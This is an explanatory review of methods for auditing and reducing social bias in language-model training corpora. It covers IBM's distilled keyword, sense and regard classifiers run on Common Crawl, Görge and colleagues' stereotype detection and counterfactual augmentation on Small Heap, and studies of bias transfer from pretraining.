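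Better models reduce the risk, but accuracy on the labelling task explained only 8% of the variation in that risk, while the choice of task explained 21%. The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% on average. Even so, a dishonest researcher who chose among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

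Human labels are the best protection against false findings. Analyses of 100 human labels found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, while analyses that mixed human and model labels without a correction did so 30% to 40% of the time. However, small samples miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the model's errors also reduce false findings, but they increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

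An audit of training text also needs a human-labelled sample that is large enough for each group. To detect a gap like Hy4's reliably, an auditor would need about 120 hateful texts about each of the two groups compared. If 1% of the texts about a group are hateful, the auditor would have to read about 12,000 of them, chosen at random, to find 120. Reading only the texts that the model flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the hateful texts that the model misses. Testing the model first on sentences that differ only in the group they mention, as Wang and Song did, takes much less reading and can reveal uneven errors before anyone runs the model on a corpus.

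## Auditing Common Crawl with small classifiers trained on a language model's labels

Running a large language model over every sentence of a training corpus would be too slow and expensive. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM Research had large models label a sample, then trained two small classifiers on those labels. They ran the classifiers on part of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in language models' training data. They used the results to find words associated with particular groups, then deleted sentences to weaken the worst associations.

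### From keywords to regard

The pipeline starts with a search for 97 keywords, 63 of which are nationalities. The rest cover race or ethnicity (seven words, including "arab", "black" and "white"), religion, disability, gender and sexuality, wealth, body weight, fertility, diet and place of residence.

The search is fast, but every later step depends on this list. Its only terms for gender and sexuality are "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans". The pipeline would skip "Women are naturally better at looking after children" because the sentence contains none of these words. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the list also has no terms for age or political belief.

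Many keywords have other meanings, so the second step is to decide whether the word refers to people. "Asian" refers to people in "Asian visitors" but not in "Asian cuisine". Other false matches include vegan nail polish, a film with poor reviews and a photographer whose first name is Christian. If such sentences stayed in, an auditor might mistake statements about Asian food for statements about Asian people.

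A small classifier makes this decision from the sentence, the keyword and a gloss, which is a short definition such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". It predicts whether the keyword has that meaning in the sentence. Researchers usually take glosses from WordNet, a database of English word senses, but WordNet doesn't separate "Asian" describing people from "Asian" describing food, so the team wrote a gloss for each keyword.

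In the third step, another small classifier labels the regard for the group as positive, negative or neutral. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced regard in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because sentiment, the overall tone of a text, can be the opposite. For example, a sentence saying that someone known for kindness died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard for that person. They trained their regard classifier on sentences that language models had generated from templates such as "XYZ worked as", so the IBM team trained a new one for ordinary web text.

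### Why distil the labels

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the answers of a large model, the teacher. Here both students started from RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, and the teachers were two versions of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

Mixtral-8x22B, the larger version, labelled 1,000 sentences per keyword for the sense classifier. It generated an explanation of how each sentence used the keyword, then an answer of yes, no or unsure, and the team counted "unsure" as no. The smaller Mixtral-8x7B labelled 50,000 sentences per keyword for regard, according to the team's earlier paper in Japanese, *事前学習データに含まれる社会的バイアスの分析と軽減* (2025).

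Mixtral-8x22B has more than a thousand times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and it writes its explanation word by word, while RoBERTa-base, the student, produces a label in one pass. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, RoBERTa-base was about 45 times as fast as the largest Llama model, even though Llama wrote no explanation. Filtering by keyword first saves more time, because the classifiers then run only on sentences that contain a keyword.

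Distillation is worthwhile only when the corpus is much larger than the sample the teacher labels. Mixtral-8x7B labelled up to 50,000 sentences for each of 97 keywords, or about 4.9 million in total. The published analysis used at most 100,000 sentences per keyword, or 9.7 million, so using the student reduced the teacher's labelling by only about half. On a corpus with billions of matching sentences, it would eliminate nearly all of that labelling.

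If Mixtral is harsher on one group than another, as newer models have been with hate speech, the classifier trained on its labels will probably repeat this bias across the whole corpus. Udagawa and colleagues suggest collecting judgements from several models or a diverse group of people instead.

### What the checks measure

The team reported three kinds of check:

| Check | Result | What it measures |
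|---|---|---|
| Sense: student against Mixtral-8x22B | Kappa of about 0.59 on average | Agreement with the teacher |
| Sense: comparisons involving people | Kappa of 0.56 to 0.70 | How clear the task is to people, and whether the models judge as people do |
| Regard: student against labels on which both Mixtral models agreed | F1 of 0.91 (micro) and 0.82 (macro) | Agreement with the teacher on clearer cases |

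Only the second row measures correctness, and only for the sense step. The researchers did the human annotation themselves, following simple guidelines, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that accompanies the paper. They checked only some of the keywords. Human agreement was low for a few, such as "wheelchair", so those may have no clear right answer for a classifier to learn.

The regard scores are high partly because the team kept only test sentences that both Mixtral models had labelled the same way, which removes many of the hard ones. Micro-F1 (0.91) counts every sentence equally, while macro-F1 (0.82) counts every label equally, so the gap suggests that the student does worse on the rarer labels. Negative regard is a minority label for every racial group, and the team later bases its deletions on it.

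Agreement between the models is weak evidence that their labels are correct. In one printed example, Mixtral and the student both labelled "Although she was overweight, he still loved every part of her" as positive regard for the overweight person, but many readers would find the "although" insulting. Having people outside the team label a few hundred sentences for regard would have shown how common such cases are. This is feasible, since Sheng and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.67 on regard, though for simpler sentences.

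### Two association scores

The team's first score measures how much more often a word appears with one group than with comparable groups. It extends a measure by Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, who compared how often each word occurs near female and male words. For a word w and a group a:

frequency score = p(w | a) ÷ average p(w | a) across the groups in the class

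Here p(w | a) is the share of sentences mentioning group a that also contain the word w. A score of 1 means w is as common with group a as with the average group.

The second score adds the regard label r:

combined score = the smaller of the frequency score and p(r | w, a) ÷ average p(r | w, a) across the three labels

Among sentences that contain the word and mention the group, p(r | w, a) is the share with label r. The three shares add up to 1, so their average is one third, and the regard part of the formula is three times the share. The score is the smaller of the two numbers, so a word scores high only if it is both unusually common with the group and usually accompanied by that regard.

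Suppose there are only three groups, with 10,000 sentences each. These counts are invented:

| Word | Arab | Black | White | Frequency score for "arab" | Negative share with "arab" | Combined score, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| palestinian | 270 | 10 | 20 | 2.7 | 20% | 0.6 |
| terrorist | 120 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 80% | 2.0 |
| generosity | 30 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 0% | 0 |

For "terrorist", the rates are 1.2%, 0.2% and 0.4%, which average 0.6%, so the frequency score is 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2.0. The regard part is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the combined score is the smaller of the two, 2.0. "Palestinian" has the highest frequency score, but its combined score is only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so "terrorist" moves to the top of the negative list.

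The combined score cannot exceed 3, although the frequency score can reach 53 in the team's comparison of 53 nationalities. A word that occurs almost exclusively with one nationality can therefore rank no higher than one that is three times as common as average.

### What the second score adds

These are some of the highest-ranked words in Common Crawl:

| Keyword | By frequency | With positive regard | With negative regard |
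|---|---|---|---|
| arab | palestinian, israeli, syrian, iraqi | astronaut, generosity, orchestra, poets | terrorist, assaults, wounded, bomb |
| black | unarmed, brutality, custody, systemic | essence, uplifting, creatives | fatally, cops, shot, misconduct |
| white | supremacist, collar, privileged, middle-aged | teammates, educated, kid | supremacist, racists, mob, raped |

For "arab", the frequency list consists mostly of places and nationalities, which don't indicate prejudice, while the combined score reveals one hostile and one flattering stereotype. For "white", "supremacist" tops both lists, but only the combined score shows that it usually appears with negative regard.

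"Collar" is the second most frequent word for "white", evidently because of "white-collar" jobs. The sense classifier should have removed those sentences, so it missed a fairly common false match.

The negative lists also mix words about people who do harm with words about people who suffer it. "Fatally", "shot" and "misconduct" beside "black" seem to come from reports of police violence against Black people, and "wounded" beside "arab" may have a similar origin. Mixtral's instructions define negative regard by bad character, lack of ability or crimes, so a sentence about an innocent victim should be neutral. Some of these sentences may describe people who had committed crimes, but the classifier may also label sentences as negative because they describe someone being harmed.

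The team presents "racist" as a possible stereotype about Chinese people, but the word could also come from reports of racist attacks on Chinese people. A single news story can also shape a list. The positive words for Pakistanis include "nobel", "oxford", "teenager" and "survived", which probably all come from articles about Malala Yousafzai. An auditor would have to read some of the sentences containing each word before calling it a stereotype.

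### Comparison with SeeGULL

To test the scores, the team checked how many known stereotypes about the 53 nationalities appeared near the top of each list. They took the stereotypes from the *SeeGULL* dataset (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023). Language models suggested pairs for it, such as "Italian, gangsters", and three annotators from the relevant region said whether each pair was a commonly held opinion. At least one annotator recognised 7,750 pairs, covering 179 groups, and all three recognised 1,171.

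The table shows the share of these stereotypes that each score placed among its top words for the nationality.

| Top words examined | Negative, frequency | Negative, combined | Positive, frequency | Positive, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 17.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 200 | 14.0% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| 300 | 16.2% | 39.0% | 9.8% | 16.8% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 47.1% | 15.8% | 24.7% |

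The combined score does better throughout. The unrounded percentages fit totals of 136 negative and 899 positive stereotypes. On those totals, the combined score's top 50 words included 19 negative stereotypes instead of 5, and its top 500 included 64 instead of 34, which is still less than half of the 136.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with nationality. Words like "corrupt" and "violent" tend to appear in sentences that show negative regard, whoever the sentence is about. The combined score therefore ranks unpleasant words higher in general, and nearly all the negative stereotypes are unpleasant words. A fairer baseline would have applied the frequency score only to words from a standard list of negative terms.

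The other group is also not strictly "positive". It includes every stereotype whose attribute all three raters marked "not offensive", such as the idea that Nepalese people are mountaineers. The raters lived in North America. Jha and colleagues warn that their dataset is incomplete and should not be used to prove a lack of bias, so a word may be harmful even if the dataset omits it.

### Why "white" has the most negative sentences

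More than 20% of the sentences about white people had negative regard, the highest share of any racial group, and very few had positive regard. Taken literally, this would mean the English-language web portrays white people most negatively.

A more likely explanation is that writers seldom mention that somebody is white. An article about a white chemist usually calls her a chemist, while one about a racist attack may well state the attackers' race. Linguists use the term markedness for this habit of labelling the less expected identity and leaving the default unlabelled. The keyword search finds only sentences that contain the label, so its results for white people come largely from texts about race.

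The classifier may add to the problem. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten fine-tuned models judged the sentiment of sentences that differed only in the racial group they mentioned. On one set of templates, most of the models wrongly called harmless sentences negative more often when they mentioned White people than for the average group. The RoBERTa models did this even with neutral job descriptions. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the cause is markedness in the models' training data, though they could not test this directly.

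They did not examine the IBM classifier, which learned from real sentences about white people and may behave differently. The IBM team could test this by replacing "white" with "asian" in a few thousand sentences and counting how many labels change.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of image captions, gives a different ranking. It groups captions by the people in the pictures, so a caption can count for a group without naming it. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions (40%), and their representation was 206% higher among captions with crime words. This supports the association between Arabs and violence that the IBM team found, but captions are a different kind of text, and the audit measured sentiment instead of regard.

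### Cutting the negative sentences

Udagawa and colleagues then deleted negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. If 200 of 1,000 sentences about white people were negative, they would keep about 8 of those and delete the other 192. This table shows the rate at which each word appeared beside the keyword after the deletions, as a percentage of its earlier rate.

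| Keyword | Word | Rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| arab | terrorist | 46% |
| arab | assaults | 26% |
| arab | generosity, hospitality | up to 112% |
| white | supremacist | 19% |
| white | racists | 18% |

The rate for "generosity" rises because the total number of sentences shrinks while the number containing the word stays roughly the same. A rise to 112% means that the team deleted at least 11% of the sentences about Arab people, so about 12% had been negative. This implies that nearly two-thirds of the sentences with both "arab" and "terrorist" had negative regard. The team kept most of the others, so the rate for "terrorist" fell only to 46%.

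This is more selective than deleting every sentence that contains both words. It would keep one of the paper's examples, which says that not every white person is racist, but could delete a report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments.

The lower rates are not independent evidence that the corpus has become fairer. The team picked words that occur in sentences the classifier had marked as negative and then deleted most of those sentences, so the rates had to fall.

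The 1% also counts only the sentences that the classifier labels as negative. Suppose the classifier finds only 160 of the 200 negative sentences and labels no others as negative. After the deletion, about 8 of those 160 remain, along with the 40 it missed, so the true negative share is nearly 6%.

### Is equal regard the right target?

Udagawa and colleagues argue for balancing the training data because some bias appears only across many texts. A news report about protests against racist white police officers is harmless alone, but thousands of similar reports could teach a model to associate white people with racism. No single report deserves removal, so the team proposes keeping fewer of them. The Common Crawl text had already passed through a toxicity filter, so this remaining kind of bias is the relevant one.

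The argument is reasonable where coverage is out of proportion to events, for example if newspapers mention a suspect's origin mainly when the suspect is Arab. But many negative sentences report real events. "Roof", which ranks high on the negative list for "white", is probably Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in 2015. Deleting about 96% of the negative sentences about white people would remove much of what a model could learn about lynching, apartheid and white supremacist violence. Accounts that don't mention the perpetrators' race would remain, so the model might still learn that the events occurred but learn less about who was responsible.

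Other negative sentences concern one individual. One of the team's examples, about a female doctor who pleaded no contest to charges over a fire in 1995, counts as negative regard for the keyword "female". Such a sentence is accurate and is not a generalization about women. It contributes to a bias only if women's crimes appear in the corpus more than men's, relative to how often they occur, and a cap on negative regard does not adjust for those rates.

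Capping the negative share at 1% does not make regard equal either. White people would still have very few positive sentences, and the flattering stereotype of Arab generosity would become slightly more prominent. A developer could instead set the cap at the average negative share for the class, which would remove far fewer true reports, or add neutral and positive text about the worst-affected groups. Both options still require the developer to judge what a fair portrayal would look like, which can't be determined from regard labels.

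Deletion is also difficult in practice because the team worked with separate sentences, while developers train models on whole documents. Deleting one sentence from an article can leave the next one without its subject, and deleting the whole article also removes any neutral or positive sentences in it.

### The missing test

Udagawa and colleagues did not train a language model on the balanced text because training one from scratch is extremely expensive. In the Japanese paper, they said they planned to do this next and test the model on existing bias benchmarks. They do not seem to have published such a test since, so it is unknown whether a model trained on the balanced text would associate Arabs with terrorism any less.

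A first test of balancing regard could use small models, which take little compute to train. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models from scratch on a gender-balanced corpus and found less bias than in models trained on the original corpus. That experiment added gender-swapped sentences and deleted nothing, so it doesn't show that balancing regard would work. But the same set-up could compare a small model trained on the IBM team's balanced text with one trained on an equally large random sample.

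## Debiasing a training corpus and testing the models trained on it

The IBM team balanced its corpus but did not train a model on it. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) measured gender, age and religious bias in a corpus of 50 million tokens (words and parts of words), deleted or rewrote sentences to reduce it, and fine-tuned three language models on the version edited to reduce gender bias. The corpus became more balanced by their own measure, but in most comparisons on standard bias tests, the models did no better than models fine-tuned on unchanged text.

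The corpus, Small Heap, mixes web pages, news and English Wikipedia articles. Marion Bartl and Susan Leavy had assembled it to resemble the training data of GPT-3. The pipeline that Görge and colleagues ran on it handles one demographic axis at a time and has four components:

1. Word lists identify the sentences that mention each group.
2. The demographic representation score measures how far those mentions depart from equal shares.
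3. A detector finds stereotypes and scores their strength, and the pipeline deletes the strongest.
4. Counterfactual data augmentation rewrites other sentences with the group swapped.

### Word lists

Like the IBM team's pipeline, this one examines only sentences that contain a listed word. GPT-4.1 generated candidate words for each group, and a member of the team checked them. A word had to refer to the group unambiguously, without relying on a stereotype or a personal name. The checker rejected "manager" as a male word, for example, and "European" as a Christian one. For gender, 142 of the 324 most frequent word pairs passed, including "he" and "she", and "waiter" and "waitress".

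Some doubtful words remain, as in bipol's lists. The list for middle age contains the word "middle" on its own, so the program probably counts "Middle East" as a mention of middle-aged people.

### The demographic representation score

Researchers at Stanford devised this score to measure what models write, and Görge and colleagues applied it to training text. For M groups, it is

score = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |the group's share of mentions − 1/M|.

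Small Heap has 235,461 female mentions (28.4%) and 592,243 male mentions (71.6%). Each share is 21.6 percentage points from 50%, so the score is ½ × (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216. The score is also the share of mentions that would have to switch groups to make the groups equal, which here is 178,391 mentions.

The score is 0 when all M groups have equal shares of the mentions and highest when one group has every mention. That group is then 1 − 1/M above its equal share, and the other groups are together 1 − 1/M below theirs, so the maximum score is 1 − 1/M. The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. By that formula, the maximum would be 0.33 for age and 0.20 for religion, but the team's own scores for both are higher.

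| Axis | Mentions in Small Heap | Score | True maximum | Score ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 592,243 male; 235,461 female | 0.216 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Age | 42,281 young; 12,101 old; 6,977 middle-aged | 0.356 | 0.67 | 53% |
| Religion | 16,725 Christian; 5,416 Muslim; 4,227 Jewish; 724 Hindu; 377 Buddhist | 0.409 | 0.80 | 51% |

Scores on different axes should be compared relative to each axis's maximum, because the maximums differ. The raw score for religion is almost twice the score for gender, but the two are much closer as shares of their maximums.

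The team tested the score on a gender-neutral version of Small Heap, in which Bartl and Leavy had replaced words such as "he" with "they". The score fell from 0.216 to 0.145, as it should. Once the gender lists include their 30 most frequent words, each further word changes the score by less than 0.00001. Omitting a rare word therefore has almost no effect on the score, but a mistake about a frequent word, such as "middle", still has its full effect.

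The score does not show which group an imbalance favours. It also does not measure what the texts say about people, so a corpus in which every woman is a nurse and every man is a surgeon could score 0.

Equal shares are also a debatable target for religion. Jewish people are about 0.2% of the world's population, yet a perfect score would require a fifth of all religious mentions to be Jewish. Görge and colleagues point out that users can replace the equal shares with population shares.

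### Detecting stereotypes and scoring their strength

In the first step of stereotype detection, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answers a fixed series of questions about each sentence. These questions include whether the sentence names a social group, whether it states a belief or a fact, and whether it describes the group's behaviour or traits. The last question is whether the sentence contains a stereotype.

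This step flags many harmless sentences, so a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then records how each flagged sentence is worded, including whether it is about a whole group or one person, whether it describes a passing act or a lasting trait, and whether the description is negative. A linear regression combines these answers in a weighted sum to give a strength score between 0 and 1. The team fitted the weights to 142 sentences from CrowS-Pairs that people had already rated for strength.

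The larger model therefore never rates how bad a stereotype is, and a reader can trace a score to specific features of the wording. The claim that men want only sex and have no interest in raising children scores 0.86. But harmless sentences can have the same grammar as a stereotype. "He's a muslim somali immigrant" scores 0.72, and a report of a woman calling some people racist and sexist scores 0.99.

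### Detectors on ordinary text

Görge and colleagues compared their detector with three others on a part of StereoSet from which they had removed faulty items, and on 134 sentences from Small Heap that they labelled themselves.

| Detector | Accuracy, StereoSet | Accuracy, Small Heap | Macro-F1, Small Heap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's first step | 93.4% | 68.7% | 65.6% |
| The team's two steps | 93.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
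| ALBERT-V2 | 93.4% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| Perspective (identity attack) | 83.7% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.5% | 68.7% | 53.8% |

ALBERT-V2 is a small classifier that other researchers had trained on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoQueer and SeeGULL combined. It had not been trained on Small Heap, so testing it there showed how it performed on an unfamiliar dataset, a test that the study by Majumdar and colleagues lacked. Its accuracy was 35 points lower on Small Heap than on StereoSet. A high score on text from a detector's own training datasets is therefore poor evidence that it will work on a real corpus.

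The accuracy figures for Small Heap are less impressive than they look, because most of its sentences contain no stereotype. The team judged 8 of the 134 sentences very stereotyping and 23 somewhat stereotyping, which leaves 103 without a stereotype. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore be right 76.9% of the time. Only the two-step detector does better, by four sentences, and its accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points because the sample is so small. All the detectors compare better with this baseline on macro-F1, where it would score only 43%.

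From the printed scores, the first step seems to have found about 27 of the 31 stereotypes and wrongly flagged about 38 other sentences. Adding the strength score cut the false alarms to about 14 but caused about nine more stereotypes to be missed. This second result may be optimistic, because the team chose the score's cut-off (0.69) on the same 134 sentences. In a separate check on 150 flagged sentences about age, the best macro-F1 was 60%.

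The sample is not representative of the corpus either. The team ran four models on 10,000 sentences and picked roughly equal numbers of sentences flagged by none, one, two, three and all four models. The resulting sample had enough stereotypes to study, but also an unusually large number of hard cases.

In the whole corpus, the detector marked 15,645 sentences for deletion, or 2.8% of those that mention a group on one of the three axes. Nobody has checked a random sample of the marked sentences. Görge and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable for now, reasoning that deleting too many sentences should not hinder bias reduction. The total loss is small, but the examples suggest that the detector may disproportionately delete reports about prejudice and research findings about women.

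### Swapping one group for another

The last component, counterfactual data augmentation, changes sentences such as "He is a software developer" to "She is a software developer". Researchers often keep both versions, but Görge and colleagues replaced the original so that the corpus would not grow.

They compared two methods. The basic one swaps words in half of the eligible sentences, from the most-mentioned group to another, and picks a replacement of the same part of speech at random. The careful one differs in four ways:

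- It skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical word, such as "president" or "war", because a swap could make them false.
- It estimates how many sentences it needs to change to bring the representation score near 0.
- A language model picks the replacement word 80% of the time, and the program picks at random otherwise.
- A language model checks each new sentence for grammar and factual errors.

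One person then judged 100 sentences for each axis. A decision counted as correct if the new sentence was acceptable or the method had rightly left the original unchanged.

| Axis and method | Sentences changed | Score before | Score after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, basic | 189,667 (38%) | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 80,279 (16%) | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, basic | 18,056 (34%) | 0.356 | 0.054 | 23% |
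| Age, careful | 1,306 (2%) | 0.356 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, basic | 6,124 (30%) | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 1,216 (6%) | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

For age and religion, the team could make the corpus more balanced or keep most sentences sound, but not both. The careful method hardly changed the scores, and it was correct more often partly because it left sentences unchanged. According to the paper's text, more than 70% of its decisions were correct on every axis, but the paper's table gives 46% for religion.

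The basic method probably overcorrected for gender. Balancing the corpus required changing 178,391 male mentions to female. The method changed 189,667 sentences, each with at least one male word, so it went past equality if it only swapped male words for female ones, as the paper describes. The corpus would then have been about 62% female. Because the score ignores direction, that gives the same 0.121 as a corpus that is 62% male, and the reversal appears in the paper as a 44% reduction in bias. The careful method seems to have stopped short of equality, with about 58% of mentions still male.

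Gender is easier to swap because English marks it even where it is irrelevant. "The engineer said she would review the code" is just as natural with "he". Writers seldom mention religion unless it matters to the story, so changing it often changes the facts. In one Small Heap sentence, a Catholic school fires a teacher after she names her female partner in an obituary. The basic method changed the school to a "muni" school, after a Hindu word for a sage, and the careful method changed it to a Hindu school. The second version is grammatical, but it is wrong about which religion's school fired the teacher.

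The instructions to the language model may have contributed. In one worked example, the recommended replacement for "Buddhist" in a sentence about a monk is "Jewish", because the result "flows well", even though Judaism has no monks.

Gender swaps can also create false statements. Both methods gave a female pronoun to the billionaire who wanted to split California into six states, evidently the investor Tim Draper. The careful method's filter lists "election" and "vote" as political words but not "ballot", so it didn't exempt this sentence from swapping. The filter also leaves men dominant in texts about politics and war, and a model could learn from these texts that power belongs to men.

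### Models trained on the changed corpus

The team tested only the gender versions on models. It used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and compared five versions of each:

- the pretrained model, without further training
- a control, fine-tuned on unchanged sentences from Small Heap that mention gender, in about the same quantity as the changed text
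- a model fine-tuned on Bartl and Leavy's gender-neutral text
- a model fine-tuned on the text from the basic method
- a model fine-tuned on the text from the careful method.

The last two versions also lacked the deleted stereotypes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of deleting sentences from the effect of rewriting them.

HellaSwag measures ability by the share of everyday scenes for which a model picks the sensible continuation. The other four tests measure bias. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to Reddit sentences about a disadvantaged group and to the same sentences about its counterpart, and gives a t-value that is 0 if there is no difference. HONEST counts hurtful completions of sentences about people. A corrected edition of CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, ideally 0.5.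 The BBQ score covers only stories that leave the answer open, and its ideal value is 0.

| Model and text | HellaSwag | RedditBias | HONEST | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B**, pretrained | 0.375 | −1.42 | 0.158 | 0.525 | 0.012 |
| Control | 0.376 | −1.17 | 0.182 | 0.513 | 0.002 |
| Neutral | 0.380 | −1.00 | 0.132 | 0.550 | 0.196 |
| Basic | 0.372 | −1.43 | 0.178 | 0.566 | 0.080 |
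| Careful | 0.374 | −1.52 | 0.197 | 0.538 | 0.001 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B**, pretrained | 0.477 | −1.24 | 0.208 | 0.638 | 0.112 |
| Control | 0.445 | −0.80 | 0.146 | 0.644 | 0.065 |
| Neutral | 0.448 | −0.99 | 0.214 | 0.625 | −0.049 |
| Basic | 0.443 | −1.20 | 0.148 | 0.613 | 0.059 |
| Careful | 0.442 | −1.08 | 0.159 | 0.616 | 0.050 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, pretrained | 0.600 | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.641 | 0.112 |
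| Control | 0.536 | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.603 | 0.016 |
| Neutral | 0.549 | −1.47 | 0.146 | 0.641 | 0.155 |
| Basic | 0.540 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.631 | 0.056 |
| Careful | 0.546 | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.625 | 0.077 |

Four bias tests on three models make twelve comparisons. The careful version beats the pretrained model in nine of them, and the basic version beats it in eight. But both versions, like the neutral text, beat the control in only four.

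### What earlier studies left out

Görge and colleagues name four earlier studies that judged a debiasing method by comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one, and only two that also had a control. Without a control, researchers attribute the effects of fine-tuning itself to the changed data.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama's BBQ score fell from 0.112 to 0.077 after fine-tuning on the careful text. A study without a control would report that debiasing had removed nearly a third of the bias. But fine-tuning on the unchanged text lowered the score to 0.016, so on this test the changes to the data made the result worse. Görge and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies, so it is unknown how much of the gains reported there would remain after comparison with a control.

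It is unclear why ordinary text lowers bias scores. The control had trained for ten passes over news and encyclopaedia sentences, and it may have become worse at the tasks the tests require. BBQ, for example, is scored by searching a model's free-form answer for one of the expected options, so a model that no longer answers questions properly also gives fewer stereotyped answers. The drop in HellaSwag fits this explanation for the two Llama models. The control lost as much accuracy as the debiased versions, or nearly as much, so the loss comes from the fine-tuning itself rather than from reducing bias.

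The tests are also too noisy to rank the fine-tuned versions reliably. None of the twelve has a RedditBias t-value beyond ±1.96, the usual threshold for a significant difference, so −1.16 is not meaningfully better than −1.55. The CrowS-Pairs scores are all consistent with a test set of 320 pairs. If that is the size of the set, the control and the careful version of the largest model differ by seven pairs. The paper reports one training run per version, and a different random seed could have shifted the scores. The results therefore give no good reason to believe that changing the data helped on these tests, though they don't establish that it had no effect.

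### Completing sentences about jobs

The team's own test was closer to what it had changed in the data. The models completed "The nurse is a", "The engineer is a" and 18 similar sentences, 100 times each. Ten of the jobs are stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male. Görge and colleagues report a representation score and a direction for each half, which convert to the share of gendered words that are female:

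| Model and text | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B**, pretrained | 78% | 36% | 42 |
| Control | 85% | 29% | 55 |
| Neutral | 86% | 46% | 40 |
| Basic | 98% | 85% | 14 |
| Careful | 95% | 65% | 30 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B**, pretrained | 73% | 25% | 48 |
| Control | 72% | 19% | 53 |
| Neutral | 66% | 22% | 44 |
| Basic | 88% | 59% | 29 |
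| Careful | 87% | 51% | 36 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, pretrained | 71% | 21% | 50 |
| Control | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Neutral | 55% | 23% | 32 |
| Basic | 85% | 64% | 21 |
| Careful | 74% | 53% | 22 |

Here the changed text clearly had an effect. With the careful method, the largest model's completions for occupations such as engineer and mechanic went from 21% to 53% female. But its completions for nurses and secretaries also became more female, rising from 71% to 74%, and the smaller models shifted much further in that direction. Görge and colleagues call this over-correction and attribute it to one-directional swapping, which puts women into sentences about men but never the reverse.

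The gap between the columns arguably measures the stereotype better than the distance of each column from 50%. A model that associated no job with either sex would give the same share in both columns, even if that share were 70%. For all three models, the gap is smaller with both rewriting methods than with the pretrained model or the control. Qwen's result is less certain, because shares close to 100% leave little room for a gap. The smaller gaps in the two Llama models are the study's best evidence that changing the data can weaken an association in the model, but they concern only one kind of association, in twenty sentences of identical form.

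### Is the training data the right place to act?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, had already questioned whether reducing bias in a pretrained model also reduces it in the systems that others build from it. They tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that bias from pretraining carries over into classifiers fine-tuned from the model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa into two classifiers. One inferred people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and the other identified toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

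They first changed RoBERTa itself, by adding random noise to the numbers that represent words, subtracting the component of those numbers associated with gender, or discarding the pretraining. The classifiers' biases barely changed. After they removed the gender component, the occupation classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even without any pretraining, its pattern of errors across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern, so the biographies alone must have been enough to produce that pattern.

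A regression led to the same conclusion. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the classifier's recognition of women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the wrong direction. Steed and colleagues advise developers to focus on the data for the specific task. The title of a later paper, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), is a stronger statement of that position.

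Simple repairs to the fine-tuning data did not remove bias from a pretrained model. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation left the pattern of errors almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). In the toxicity task, the researchers removed every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning comments, but RoBERTa still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. It must have learned that association in pretraining. When the researchers used the same filtered comments to train a model that had not been pretrained, the old pattern of bias disappeared.

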